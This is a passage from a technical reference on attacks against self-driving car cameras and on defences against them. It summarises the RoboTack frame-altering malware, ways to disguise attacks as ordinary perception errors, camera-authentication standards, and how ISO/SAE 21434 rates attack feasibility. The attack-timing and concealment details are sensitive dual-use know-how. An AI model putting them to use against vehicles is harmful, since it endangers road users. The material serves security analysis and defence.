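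This advantage probably matters to fewer criminals than it might seem. Car thieves already inject false messages into the CAN bus. AutoGuide's *Have You Heard About The Newest Way Toyotas Are Being Stolen?* describes a device that makes the car behave as if a valid key were present, which lets thieves unlock it and start the engine. They use it on parked cars, so they don't need a way to make a car stop.

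Forged signs would be more useful for robbing a vehicle on the road. A supervising driver who sees no sign might press the accelerator, so the best target would be a driverless vehicle with valuable cargo. The robber would probably prefer a red light to a stop sign, since a car normally drives on soon after stopping at a sign.

### RoboTack

Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, make the fullest case for altering images when commands are out of reach. They designed a malicious program called RoboTack, which changes the frames from one camera to make a car misjudge where another vehicle or a pedestrian is going. They assume that the attacker:

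- has the source code of the driving software, either because it is public or through a dishonest employee
- can read and change the live camera feed, using a device that taps an Ethernet camera's cable
- can't forge driving commands, because the CAN bus is encrypted.

They acknowledge that they "skirt the problem of defining the threat model" and ask what an attacker could do with this access. The second assumption relies on Argus, now PlaxidityX, having replaced the video from a rear-view camera.

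RoboTack makes three decisions, the first of which is what to attack. It starts with the object closest to the car. If that object is in the car's lane, RoboTack can make it seem to move out of the lane or disappear, so that the car doesn't slow down. If the object is beside the lane, RoboTack can make it seem to move in, so that the car brakes for no reason. RoboTack doesn't attack if the object is already doing what the false images would show.

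It then decides when to attack, using the car's safety margin:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here *d_safe* is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and *d_stop* is the distance it needs to stop comfortably. A small neural network, trained on simulated attacks, predicts the margin after *k* altered frames. RoboTack looks for the smallest *k* that brings the margin below a threshold. RoboTack waits if this would take so many frames that someone might detect the attack.

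Finally, it changes the pixels so that the detector places the object slightly to one side. Driving software smooths small errors like this with a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction of how the object should move. The filter is designed for errors that fall randomly on both sides of the true position. The sum of *n* random errors of typical size σ is usually only about σ√n, because many cancel out, but *n* errors of size σ in the same direction add up to nσ. After 16 frames, that is 16σ instead of about 4σ.

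Each error stays within the detector's normal range. RoboTack usually shifts the object's apparent position for only 4 to 20 frames, then holds it there, so the car's software has little data from which to detect that the errors are consistently to one side.

Jha and colleagues tested RoboTack on Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in the LGSVL simulator. The simulated car had two cameras and a lidar unit and usually travelled at 45 km/h. The table gives the results for each scenario.

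| Scenario | False impression | Median frames altered | Emergency braking | Accidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following a slower car | It disappears | 48 | 53.5% | 31.7% |
| Following a slower car | It leaves the lane | 65 | 37.3% | 17.3% |
| Pedestrian crossing the road | They disappear | 14 | 94.4% | 82.6% |
| Pedestrian crossing the road | They leave the lane | 32 | 97.8% | 84.1% |
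| Parked car beside the lane | It enters the lane | 48 | 94.6% | – |
| Pedestrian beside the lane | They enter the lane | 24 | 78.5% | – |
| Mixed traffic, random attack | Random | 15 to 85 (range) | 2.3% | 0% |

Across the first four rows, 52.6 percent of runs ended in an accident. The rate was 83 percent with pedestrians and 22 percent with vehicles. Lidar detected pedestrians only at shorter distances, so it corrected the camera later. At 15 frames a second, fourteen frames last just under a second, and the car travels about 12 metres in that time.

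Jha and colleagues counted an "accident" whenever the safety margin fell below 4 metres, because the simulator stopped when objects came that close to each other. Some of those cars might have stopped before hitting anything.

The random attack is also a poor baseline because it took place in different traffic. A fairer comparison uses the same scenarios and false impressions but starts the attack at a random time. Accidents then fell from 52.6 to 5.1 percent, and emergency braking from 75.2 to 27.0 percent. Good timing therefore still made accidents about ten times as common.

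### RoboTack's assumptions in current cars

Source code is available for Apollo and openpilot, but not for most commercial driving systems. An attacker can extract software from a car they own, as Keen Lab did, but RoboTack also needs many simulated attacks to learn how the car will respond. RoboTack exploits a separate detector and tracker, which an end-to-end driving model may not have. Against a model without them, an attacker would need a different attack, although choosing the right moment should still help.

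Tapping an Ethernet link is plausible for some cameras, but most driving cameras still seem to use serializer links, which would require different hardware. In either case, the attacker would need time alone with the car. Speed could also be a problem. At 15 frames a second, RoboTack has 67 milliseconds per frame, less than half the time Yeo and colleagues' laptop needed to alter a compressed image. Jha and colleagues propose dedicated hardware for this, but in their experiments they made the changes in software and didn't tap a real cable.

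The assumption about the CAN bus was optimistic in 2020, when SecOC had barely reached production cars. It is much more realistic now, at least for newer Toyotas. But a car has to meet all three conditions at once, and nobody has demonstrated RoboTack on a production car that does.

### Making an attack look like a mistake

Even an intruder who can send commands may prefer to alter images, because a crash caused by misperception can look like an ordinary error by the driving model. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian, and investigators run the same model again on the recorded frames:

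- If the intruder sent a false steering command, the model will probably detect the pedestrian and plan a safe path, which won't match what the car did.
- If the intruder altered the frames and the car recorded the altered versions, the model will probably miss the pedestrian again, as it would after a genuine error.
- If the car recorded the original frames, the model should detect the pedestrian, and investigators will have reason to suspect tampering.

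Concealment therefore depends on where the intruder alters the frames. In Keen Lab's Tesla experiments, the copies saved for diagnosis would probably have shown the original images, because the team replaced the frames at a later stage. A device on the camera cable hides the attack better because it changes the frames before the computer can save any. An intruder with full control of the computer could delete or replace the copies, but missing recordings would also look suspicious.

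Jha and colleagues designed RoboTack to conceal its attacks. Object detectors sometimes miss an object for several frames in a row, and RoboTack keeps its attacks no longer than the 99th percentile of such gaps. But they measured the normal gaps in only ten minutes of simulated driving and didn't test whether the attacks would deceive an investigator. RoboTack also times its errors for the most dangerous moments, whereas genuine errors happen at harmless moments too. One crash wouldn't reveal that pattern, but several might. The disguise therefore suits an attack on one person better than an attack on a whole fleet, where many cars failing at once would make investigators suspect a common cause.

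False commands can also be hard to notice while the car is moving. In the openpilot simulations, 1,197 of the 1,201 hazards occurred without any warning from the system. Altering images instead helps an intruder mainly by changing what investigators find afterwards.

### When altering images is redundant

Whether altering images gives an intruder anything extra depends on where they are and how the car protects its commands.

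| Intruder's position | Can they send driving commands? | What altering images adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full control of the driving computer | Usually, even if the car authenticates them | Mainly concealment |
| An ECU on an unprotected control network | Yes | Little, and the images are usually out of reach |
| An ECU on the cameras' Ethernet network, with commands filtered or authenticated | No, unless they get past the protection | A way to influence the driving |
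| A device on a camera cable, with unprotected control wiring | Yes, by connecting to that wiring instead | Mainly concealment |
| A device on a camera cable, with authenticated commands | No, unless they obtain a key | A way to influence the driving |

The argument that altering images is redundant is strongest for a remote intruder in a car with serializer links, because the intruder can reach the frames only by taking over the computer that also sends the commands. It is weakest for a car that authenticates its commands but accepts unauthenticated video over a shared network. Such cars could become more common if manufacturers move driving cameras to Ethernet and protect only the control messages.

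## Authenticating camera data

Car makers can authenticate a car's video as well as its driving commands, so that the driving computer accepts only frames from its own camera that nobody changed on the way. Authentication requires secret keys in both the camera and the computer, unlike the random frame widths that Peri and Wool tested.

### Checking the camera and agreeing on a key

Fowler, Chen and Johnson (2023), engineers at the sensor maker OmniVision, describe a typical system in *Cyber Security for CMOS Image Sensors*:

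1. When the car starts, the sensor sends the computer a certificate, which contains the sensor's public key and a digital signature from a trusted source, such as the sensor's manufacturer.
2. The computer checks the signature with a public key stored in its own memory.
3. The computer creates a random session key, encrypts it with the sensor's public key and sends it to the sensor. Only a sensor with the matching private key can decrypt it.
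4. For each frame, the sensor computes a message authentication code, or tag, from the session key, the pixels and a number it uses only once. It sends the frame, the number and the tag.
5. The computer calculates the tag for itself and rejects the frame if the two don't match.

An attacker can copy a real sensor's certificate, but can't decrypt the session key without that sensor's private key. The computer replaces the session key after a certain number of frames, because attackers can sometimes work out a key from physical measurements of a chip, such as its power use.

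The sensor in this system doesn't check the computer, so someone who replaces the computer can still receive the video. Fowler and colleagues propose that each side check the other's certificate and that both contribute to the key. Having the sensor check the computer mainly protects privacy and the camera's settings. To keep out false images, the computer has to check the sensor.

The number in step 4 can be random, but then the computer has to store every number it has received under the current key to recognize an old frame. If the number is a counter, the computer only has to store the latest value. Jang describes the same protection, in which the receiver rejects any frame that is out of sequence.

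### A tagged frame, an altered pixel and a replay

Suppose a frame has only three pixels, with values 12, 200 and 45, and its counter is 41. From the session key, both the sensor and the computer derive a secret multiplier *h* and a different secret mask *s* for each frame. In this example, *h* is 7 and the mask for frame 41 is 620. The sensor computes

tag = (12h³ + 200h² + 45h + s) mod 997

where "mod 997" means the remainder after dividing by 997. The sum is 14,851 and the remainder is 893, so the sensor sends the three pixels, the counter 41 and the tag 893. The computer gets the same result and accepts the frame.

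Now an attacker on the cable changes the middle pixel from 200 to 201. The computer's sum rises by *h*², or 49, which gives a tag of 942. The frame still carries 893, so the computer rejects it. The attacker would have to add 49 to the tag, but can't work out that number without knowing *h*.

Another attacker records the genuine frame 41 and sends it again in place of frame 42. If the counter still reads 41, the computer rejects the frame as old. If the attacker changes the counter to 42, the computer uses the mask for frame 42, say 305, and calculates a tag of 578, which doesn't match 893 either.

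A random guess at the tag has a 1 in 997 chance of succeeding in this example, compared with about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ for a 128-bit tag. The calculation is a much smaller version of GMAC, a standard method for computing tags. The sensor must never use the same mask twice, because an attacker could subtract one tag from the other to cancel the mask and then solve for *h*.

### Tagging only part of a frame

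Fowler and colleagues report that sensors often compute the tag over only part of the image, because they have limited computing power. The sensor may use the secret key to choose a random selection of pixels. If it tags *x* of the *y* pixels in a frame, an attacker who changes one pixel escapes detection with probability

1 − x/y

They call this very poor security. Cryptographers usually want the chance of a successful forgery to be below 2⁻⁹⁰, and leaving out even one of 134 million pixels would push the chance above that limit.

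That test counts a single forged pixel as a successful attack, but an attacker usually has to change many pixels to affect the driving. If a sensor tags a random tenth of the rows, an attacker who replaces *n* rows escapes detection with probability 0.9ⁿ. In Peri and Wool's experiments, a detector needed a band of 65 rows to recognize a false red light reliably and 135 for a stop sign. The attacker's chance of escaping detection in one frame would be about 0.1 percent for the light and less than one in a million for the sign.

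Random partial tagging could therefore work quite well against this kind of forgery, but only if the sensor secretly picks new regions to tag in each frame. If it always tags the same region, an attacker can put the false sign outside it.

### The MIPI Camera Security Framework

Until recently, car makers had to rely on proprietary systems to authenticate CSI-2 video. MIPI Alliance (2024) announced a standard one, the MIPI Camera Security Framework, on 29 October 2024. Mobileye, NVIDIA, Sony, onsemi and Bosch were among the companies that took part in the work. The framework consists of four specifications:

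- Camera Service Extensions (CSE) 2.0 defines how a sensor adds tags and optional encryption to its video. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE* dates it to April 2024.
- Camera Security 1.0 covers start-up checks and session keys. It uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an existing standard that lets computer components authenticate each other.
- Camera Security Profiles 1.0 defines common combinations of options, so that chips from different manufacturers can work together.
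- Command and Control Interface Service Extensions (CCISE) 1.0 adds tags and optional encryption to the camera's control channel. MIPI expected to finish it by the end of 2024 but released it in December 2025, according to MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*.

The MIPI Security Framework has two cipher suites, or sets of cryptographic methods, and both allow 128-bit or 256-bit keys. MIPI Alliance's *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework* gives the typical data rates for each suite.

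| Cipher suite | Method for tags | Encryption | Intended sensors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | AES-CMAC | None | Limited hardware, typically below 2 Gbit/s |
| Performance | AES-GMAC | Optional, with AES-CTR | Dedicated security hardware, typically above 2 Gbit/s |

An 8-megapixel driving camera that produces about 3 Gbit/s would normally need the performance suite.

Car makers can also choose how often the sensor sends a tag. The simpler protocol, Frame-Based Service Extensions Data, adds up to three packets to each frame and supports only one tag per frame. The other protocol, Service Extensions Packet, can also send a tag with each message or each type of data, so the computer can detect a change before the whole frame has arrived.

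MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* explains that a sensor can protect all, part or none of a frame, and can change the level of protection from one frame to the next. A camera could therefore support the standard while leaving most of its image untagged. In *New Camera Security Framework Addresses Security Requirements*, Hawkes and Wietfeldt (2025), who chair MIPI's security group, justify partial protection by citing limits on bandwidth, power and heat. Bandwidth seems the least important of these, because a 128-bit tag on every 1,936-pixel row would add less than 1 percent to the data at one byte per pixel.

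The protection extends from the sensor chip to the processor that receives the video. Devices between the two, including the serializer and deserializer, can pass on the tagged data but can't forge it. By contrast, the design that Lachner and Völker described in 2020 for another serializer standard protects each link separately. If the serializer and sensor are separate chips, protecting the serializer's link doesn't cover the CSI-2 wiring between them.

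MIPI's sensors compute the security tag before adding ordinary error checks. This should help the computer distinguish noise from tampering, because a frame damaged by noise normally fails the error check, while a careful attacker's frame passes it and fails the tag check. But an attacker could damage frames on purpose to make the attack look like noise.

The specifications are available only to MIPI members, which makes it harder for independent researchers to look for mistakes.

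### Authenticator chips on GMSL links

A car can also check the camera without authenticating its video. Analog Devices' *Authenticating Remote Automotive Peripherals Using GMSL Tunneling* describes a chip, the DS28C40, that a manufacturer can build into a camera with a GMSL link. When the car starts, the computer reads the chip's certificate over the control channel and sends the chip a random number to sign. A counterfeit chip could carry a copy of the certificate, but it couldn't produce the signature without the genuine chip's private key. The computer needs only public keys for this check, so it has no secret that an attacker could steal.

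Analog Devices presents the chip as protection against counterfeit cameras that a workshop might fit during a routine repair. Such a camera may have the wrong field of view or poor resolution, which could cause an accident even if nobody intended an attack.

The authenticator doesn't tag the video, so it provides much weaker protection against a spliced cable. An attacker can leave the genuine camera connected to the control channel to pass the check, while supplying images from another source.

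### MACsec for Ethernet cameras

Ethernet cameras can use MACsec, a standard that adds an authentication tag to each Ethernet packet and can also encrypt it. An attacker who has broken into another ECU can copy the camera's address but can't produce valid tags without the key. MACsec would stop the kind of forgery that Peri and Wool carried out on their test car's network, if the camera and the computer both used it and kept their keys from other devices.

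MACsec normally protects each link separately. A switch between the camera and the driving computer checks each packet as it arrives and creates a new tag before sending it on, so an intruder who takes over the switch can alter the video between those two steps. MIPI's tags would reveal the change unless the switch also had the camera's session key.

Allen, Bowden and colleagues (2023), in *WIP*, propose using MACsec only between a car's main computers. Each main computer would identify the smaller ECUs by the port they connect to and block any message type that ECU has no reason to send. This avoids the need for cryptography in every ECU, but someone with physical access could still connect another device to the camera's port.

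Chips are available that support MACsec at the speeds cameras need. Texas Instruments (2025) describes MACsec in one of its automotive Ethernet chips, and Synopsys' *Securing the Road Ahead* describes a design for chip makers that supports up to 25 Gbit/s. Neither company identifies a production car that uses MACsec for its cameras.

### Adoption in sensors and cars

Some sensors had authentication before MIPI published its standard. Rota (2023), of the sensor maker onsemi, says in *Understanding the Need for Cyber-Secure Image Sensors in ADAS* that the company began adding security features in 2018 because customers asked for them. By 2023, its sensors could prove they were genuine, tag their video and protect their settings against tampering.

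Sensors with the newer features have only just reached the market. OMNIVISION (2025) announced the OX08D20, an 8-megapixel exterior-camera sensor with security that matches CSE 2.0. The company planned to send out samples in November 2025 and begin mass production in the last quarter of 2026, so few cars, if any, are likely to have the sensor yet.

In the same month, Sony Semiconductor Solutions (2025) announced the IMX828, also an 8-megapixel sensor. Its optional security features can verify the sensor, detect altered images and protect the control channel. Sony doesn't mention CSE in the announcement, so it may use its own method. One version has the A-PHY link built into the sensor, which removes the need for a separate serializer chip and the exposed CSI-2 wiring between the sensor and that chip.

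The driving computer needs matching hardware to check the tags. In *Securing Camera Data*, Neustadter and Kalra (2026) describe a CSE 2.0 design that Synopsys sells to processor makers. It supports up to 16 security configurations at once, so each camera can have its own key.

None of these companies names a car that uses the MIPI framework. Their announcements show that suitable parts exist, but not whether any car on the road checks its video this way. A car maker could also buy a sensor with these features and leave them switched off.

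### Attacks that authentication can and can't stop

The table assumes that the sensor tags every pixel and that the driving computer checks every tag.

| Attack | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| False video from a device spliced into the cable | The computer rejects it |
| Substitute camera without a valid certificate | It fails the start-up check |
| Forged video from another ECU on the network | The computer rejects it |
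| Replay of the camera's own earlier video | The counter reveals it |
| Radio interference on the wire after the sensor | The computer rejects the damaged frames |
| False commands to the camera | The computer's check of the video doesn't stop them, but CCISE can |
| Altered sign, or a screen on another vehicle | The sensor tags the misleading image as genuine |
| Light into the lens | The sensor tags the distorted image as genuine |
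| Radio interference inside the sensor | The sensor tags the altered pixels as genuine |
| Malicious software on the driving computer | It can alter frames after the check |

An attacker who damages every frame on a cable can still deprive the car of that camera, because rejecting a damaged frame doesn't give the car a correct one. Authentication at least makes the attack easier to detect.

Authentication would probably leave most published attacks available, since only one of those that Kühr and colleagues rated involves the link.

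An attacker with enough time alone with the car might place a small screen in front of the camera. The genuine sensor would then attach valid authentication tags to its images of whatever the screen showed.

For remote attacks, the greatest gap in camera authentication is a compromised driving computer. Tencent Keen Security Lab replaced frames on a Tesla's driving computer, and a tag from the sensor wouldn't have revealed the change because the computer would already have checked the original frames. Checking the same tag later, just before the image reaches the driving model, wouldn't work either. By then the image processor has filled in colours and resized the image, so the tag no longer matches the pixels.

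Jang proposes checking and processing images in a protected part of the chip that the main operating system can't access. That design is for phones and cameras that sign their photographs. In a car, the driving model would also have to run in the protected part or receive images directly from there. Even then, an intruder might be able to change the model's output.

### Computing costs and rejected frames

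Authentication adds very little delay if dedicated hardware performs it. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which hardware MACsec changed the delay through a set of Ethernet switches by less than a microsecond, a tiny fraction of the time between camera frames.

Software can be far too slow to authenticate camera data. On one automotive development board, the fastest cryptographic method that Allen and colleagues cite processed about 14 Mbit/s, while a compressed camera stream needs about 52 Mbit/s. At that rate, one raw frame of 1936 × 1216 pixels, at one byte per pixel, would take 1.3 seconds. A hardware security module raised the speed of another method from 3.24 to 81.42 Mbit/s, which is enough for compressed video but not for raw video. Cameras with high data rates therefore need faster, dedicated circuits, which take up chip area and use power.

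Accidental errors also become more disruptive, because one wrong bit makes the tag fail. Fowler and colleagues estimate that an automotive sensor produces 10¹³ bits an hour. If one bit in 10¹² arrives wrong, the computer would reject about 10 frames an hour. Skipping 10 frames among tens of thousands shouldn't affect the driving much, but the car can't treat every failed tag as an attack. Fowler and colleagues calculate that with a simple error-correcting code, uncorrected errors would be more than 73,000 years apart, though the code needs additional computation and chip area.

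A command to a sensor is usually a few bytes, but protecting the control channel with encryption, a one-time number and a tag raises the minimum to about 48 bytes, according to Fowler and colleagues. The start-up checks also delay the first authenticated image. MIPI planned an optional faster mode for 2026 that halves the number of exchanges before secure video can begin.

### Keys and repairs

The protection fails if an attacker gets the keys. Jang notes that the security firm ElcomSoft extracted private signing keys from the software of Canon and Nikon cameras, which defeated the cameras' systems for verifying photographs. Lachner and Völker therefore require that a key taken from one car must not work in others. An attacker would then have to extract a separate key from each car, which removes much of the advantage of an attack designed for a whole fleet.

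They also want car makers to be able to bind components to a particular car, so that stolen parts are useless in other cars. This would stop an attacker from fitting a genuine camera from another car, but it complicates ordinary repairs. A workshop that replaces a camera after a collision would need a way to register the new one with the car. If only the car maker can authorize this, owners depend on the car maker for as long as they keep the car, but if every workshop can do it, a dishonest mechanic may be able to register a camera that an attacker has tampered with.

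Accepting any camera with a valid manufacturer's certificate makes repairs easier, but the car also accepts genuine parts whose private keys someone has stolen. Fowler and colleagues suggest checking online whether a certificate is still valid. Carmakers would then have to decide whether a car without a mobile connection should trust a camera.

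## Rating the feasibility of each route

Car makers can't put equal effort into stopping every attack on a camera, so they need a way to compare them. The cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO/SAE, 2021) includes the attack-potential method as one example. An attack gets more points if it takes more effort, and a higher total means the attack is less feasible.

### The point scale

An assessor scores five factors:

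- Elapsed time is how long an attacker needs to find a weakness, develop the attack and carry it out.
- Expertise ranges from a layman's to that of several experts in different fields.
- Knowledge of the target depends on how closely its maker guards the information the attacker needs.
- Window of opportunity reflects how easily the attacker can get access to the target, and for how long.
- Equipment ranges from readily available tools to several specially built ones.

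| Factor | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialized: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |
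| Feasibility, from the total | 0–13: high; 14–19: medium; 20–24: low; 25 or more: very low |

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* lists these as the standard's example values. Kühr and colleagues use the same thresholds and the same points for expertise and equipment. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) uses a different scale, which gives up to six months of work 10 points instead of 17. It cites ISO/IEC 18045, the general IT-security standard the method comes from.

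Elapsed time affects the rating most. More than a month of work adds at least 17 points, which is enough to take an attack out of the "high" band. The other four factors add at most 8, 11, 10 and 9 points, so none of them can do this alone.

### Scores for five camera attacks

The scores below are this reference's own estimates, not published ratings. They apply to a capable attacker who starts from nothing and wants to affect someone else's car, where that car doesn't authenticate its camera video. The score for the Ethernet attack accounts for the difficulty of breaking into the ECU.

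| Factor | Patterned object by the road | Light or tape on the camera | Device spliced into a serializer link | Forged video from an ECU on Ethernet | Remote chain to the driving computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | 4: design and test a pattern | 1: try it on a similar camera | 17: build hardware that alters live video | 17: break into an ECU and write the forging tool | 19: find several unknown flaws |
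| Expertise | 3: adapt published methods | 3: place the tape or time the light correctly | 8: combine fast electronics with machine learning | 6: know car networks and software flaws well | 8: attack several different computers |
| Knowledge | 0: public models can replace the car's own | 0: published research describes the effects | 3: camera settings are unpublished | 3: network details are unpublished | 3: the car's software is unpublished |
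| Window | 1: the road is public, but the target must pass | 4: needs moments beside the car or a steady beam | 10: needs hours alone with the car | 1: works when the car is online | 1: works when the car is online |
| Equipment | 0: a printer | 0: tape or a commercial flashlight | 7: a specially built device | 4: a test bench of car parts | 4: a test car and laboratory tools |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 45 | 31 | 35 |
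| Feasibility | High | High | Very low | Very low | Very low |

The roadside pattern rates high even though such patterns hid signs from commercial cars in only 2 of 30 tested combinations, because the method has no separate factor for how often an attack works. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* counts poor repeatability as extra time, since the attacker has to keep trying. If finding a pattern that fooled a particular car took two months of test drives, the total would rise from 8 to 21, and the rating would fall from high to low.

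The very low rating for the spliced device agrees with Kühr and colleagues, who gave the only link attack in their survey the lowest possible risk because it needs specialized hardware and a group of experts. An attack by a mechanic who has the car for a day would score 4 points for opportunity instead of 10, but that would only lower the total to 39.

Breaking into the ECU adds a lot to the Ethernet attack's score. The demonstrations by PlaxidityX and by Peri and Wool started with control of a device on the camera's network. An attacker who starts there might need only a month to write the forging tool, which reduces the total from 31 to 18 and gives a medium rating. Comparing feasibility ratings therefore requires checking where each attack starts.

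### Reusing a finished attack

The scores fall sharply once someone has done the development work. Suppose an attacker obtains a complete set of exploits for the driving computer, with instructions and a ready-made program. Elapsed time falls from 19 points to 0, expertise from 8 to 3, knowledge from 3 to 0 and equipment from 4 to 0. The window of opportunity stays at 1 because the car still has to be online. The total drops from 35 to 4, and the feasibility rating rises from very low to high.

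The same reasoning applies to the other attacks:

| Attack | Starting from nothing | With a finished method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patterned object by the road | 8, high | 1, high |
| Light or tape on the camera | 8, high | 4, high |
| Device spliced into a serializer link | 45, very low | 20, low |
| Forged video from an ECU on Ethernet | 31, very low | 4, high |
| Remote chain to the driving computer | 35, very low | 4, high |

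Only the spliced device remains hard to use, because the attacker still needs a device and time alone with every car. The difficulty depends on the attacker, though. A mechanic with a ready-made device would score 14, one point short of a high feasibility rating.

A remote exploit scores 4 for the second car and for the ten-thousandth, provided that they all run the vulnerable software.

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* gives a similar example that doesn't involve cameras, in which an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to make an ECU skip a software check. Developing this attack on the attacker's own ECU scores 27 points, which means very low feasibility, while repeating it on the attacker's own ECU scores 11, which means high feasibility.

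Because cars can stay in service for well over a decade, the paper recommends rating how feasible a hardware attack is for someone copying it, unless evidence shows that each ECU needs its own development work. This is a sensible precaution, but the rating then doesn't show how much effort it takes to develop the attack. Certifiers of smart cards avoid this problem by scoring the development of an attack separately from its reuse, a distinction that ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't make.

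### From feasibility to risk

A feasible attack may do little harm, so ISO/SAE 21434 combines feasibility with impact to give a risk level from 1 to 5. Impact covers safety, money, operation and privacy. For safety, a severe impact means life-threatening or fatal injuries, and a moderate one means light or moderate injuries.

The standard lets assessors use a table or a formula. Kühr and colleagues number impact *I* and feasibility *F* from 1 to 4, and their table follows

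risk = 5 · I · F / 16, rounded to a whole number, with a minimum of 1

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose tape spoils one camera's picture, and the car notices and slows down. If the impact is rated moderate, the attack's high feasibility gives it a risk of 3. A remote attack that makes the car hit a pedestrian has a severe impact, but its very low feasibility keeps the risk at 1, or 2 in the standard's example table. Once a reusable exploit exists, the risk of the remote attack rises to 5.

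Companies commonly act only on risks rated 3 or higher, according to *Automotive Hardware Attacks*. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) lists three combinations that reach level 3: moderate impact with high feasibility, major with medium, and severe with low. A severe attack with very low feasibility falls below that cut-off, so a car maker may do nothing about a remote attack chain until someone has built one.

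Kühr and colleagues rated 13 of 38 published attacks as high risk, meaning level 4 or 5. Twelve of those start in the physical world. All four attacks at level 5 use light. Two project images, one aims a laser at traffic lights and one blinds the camera with infrared. The ratings leave out elapsed time. They also leave out the number of cars an attack can affect, so they are better evidence about attacks on a single car than on a fleet.

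Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, in *Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, separate attackers with a local scope, such as one road junction, from those who control targets over a wider area. A simple way to include this difference is to estimate how many cars an attack will affect in a year:

expected number of cars = p · N

Here *p* is the chance that someone carries out the attack successfully that year, and *N* is the number of cars it would affect. Suppose a roadside pattern has a 20 percent chance and would affect 20 cars, while a remote attack has a 0.1 percent chance and would affect 100,000. The expected numbers are

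roadside pattern: 0.2 · 20 = 4 cars

remote attack: 0.001 · 100,000 = 100 cars

The remote attack is 200 times less likely but has 25 times the expected effect. If the harm per car were the same, it would carry the greater risk whenever it affected more than 4,000 cars. These numbers are only illustrative, and the real chance of a fleet-wide attack is very uncertain. Still, a car maker that defended against only the easiest attacks could miss the one with the greatest expected harm.

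### What UN Regulation 155 requires

In many countries, a manufacturer needs official approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of that approval in countries that apply the regulation. It has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. The manufacturer must:

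- run a certified cybersecurity management system, with a certificate that lasts at most three years
- carry out an exhaustive risk assessment of the vehicle type, including how its parts interact with each other and with outside systems
- protect the vehicle against the risks it identifies, and test the protection before approval
- detect and prevent attacks, and provide data that helps investigators analyse them
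- keep the risk assessment current
- report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work.

The management system must cover a vehicle type until none of its cars are still in use. The approval authority tests a vehicle to check that the protections exist, and must refuse approval if the risk assessment is incomplete. Manufacturers don't have to use the ISO/SAE 21434 point scale, though VicOne describes the standard as widely used to meet the regulation's requirements.

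The regulation's list of threats that every manufacturer must consider includes interfering with sensors, replacing a sensor with an unauthorized one, and manipulating the information a sensor collects. It also includes adding hardware for a man-in-the-middle attack, which is a good description of a device on a camera cable.

But the list doesn't mention cameras, false images or altered road signs. Its example of manipulated sensor information is someone using a magnet on a gearbox sensor. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so they can't ignore camera attacks just because the list omits them. It's unclear whether the regulation covers a sticker on a stop sign, because it defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A manufacturer might argue that the sticker doesn't threaten a component, even though it can affect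 how the car drives.

The required protections are also quite general. To guard against added man-in-the-middle hardware, UNECE requires measures to prevent and detect unauthorized access. It says only that manufacturers should consider ways to detect malicious messages inside the car. It suggests comparing data from different sources to detect manipulated sensor data, but doesn't specifically require cameras to authenticate their video.

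A more detailed threat list wouldn't necessarily help. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) reports that a workshop for the countries involved attributed the regulation's main effect to its risk-assessment requirements. The workshop also warned against using the list as a checklist.

The list may still change. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarizes a British proposal to cover risks from companies that operate automated vehicles. If someone hacked such a company, its systems might send unauthorized requests to the cars. The current rules cover risks from a manufacturer's suppliers but not from operators, which are its customers.

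### Why assessors disagree

Two competent assessors can score the same attack very differently. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* cites a criticism from within the car industry that the attack-potential method gives inconsistent and often unrealistic results. The critics found that analysts differed particularly in how they understood the window of opportunity.

Some of the points given to the five camera attacks are debatable. The table above gives remote attacks 1 point for opportunity, because an intruder can try to reach a connected car at almost any time, but Kühr and colleagues give 10 to an attack that starts remotely. With 10 points, a finished remote exploit would total 13 instead of 4, just inside the high band. The points for knowledge are also open to dispute. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* would count information as public if an attacker can recover it from a car or part they have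 bought. That would take 3 points off each of the spliced device, the Ethernet attack and the remote chain, though their first-attacker ratings would stay very low.

Choosing another method from the same standard can make a much larger difference. In the attack-vector method, the rating depends only on how the attacker reaches the target. Feasibility is high for network access, medium for access from nearby, low for local access and very low for physical access. Splicing a device into the camera cable would therefore get a very low rating even if anyone could buy the device, and a chain of remote exploits would get a high rating even if it took years to develop.

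The standard's third method uses CVSS, a scoring system for software flaws, and can't give a physical attack a better rating either. It calculates feasibility as

E = 8.22 · V · C · P · U

*V* represents how the attacker gets access, and the other factors represent the attack's complexity, the permissions it needs and whether a user has to do something. For physical access, *V* is 0.20, and the product of the other three is at most 0.556. The result can't exceed 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low, so an attack that needs physical access always rates very low.

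The attack-vector method can underrate attacks in which someone buys one part and uses it to attack a whole fleet. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* gives the example of an ECU with an open debugging port that exposes a secret shared by every car of the same type. The attack-vector method gives this a risk of 1 because someone has to touch the ECU. The attack-potential method gives it 3 points and a risk of 4. The attacker can get the secret from any ECU of that type, without touching the victim's car.

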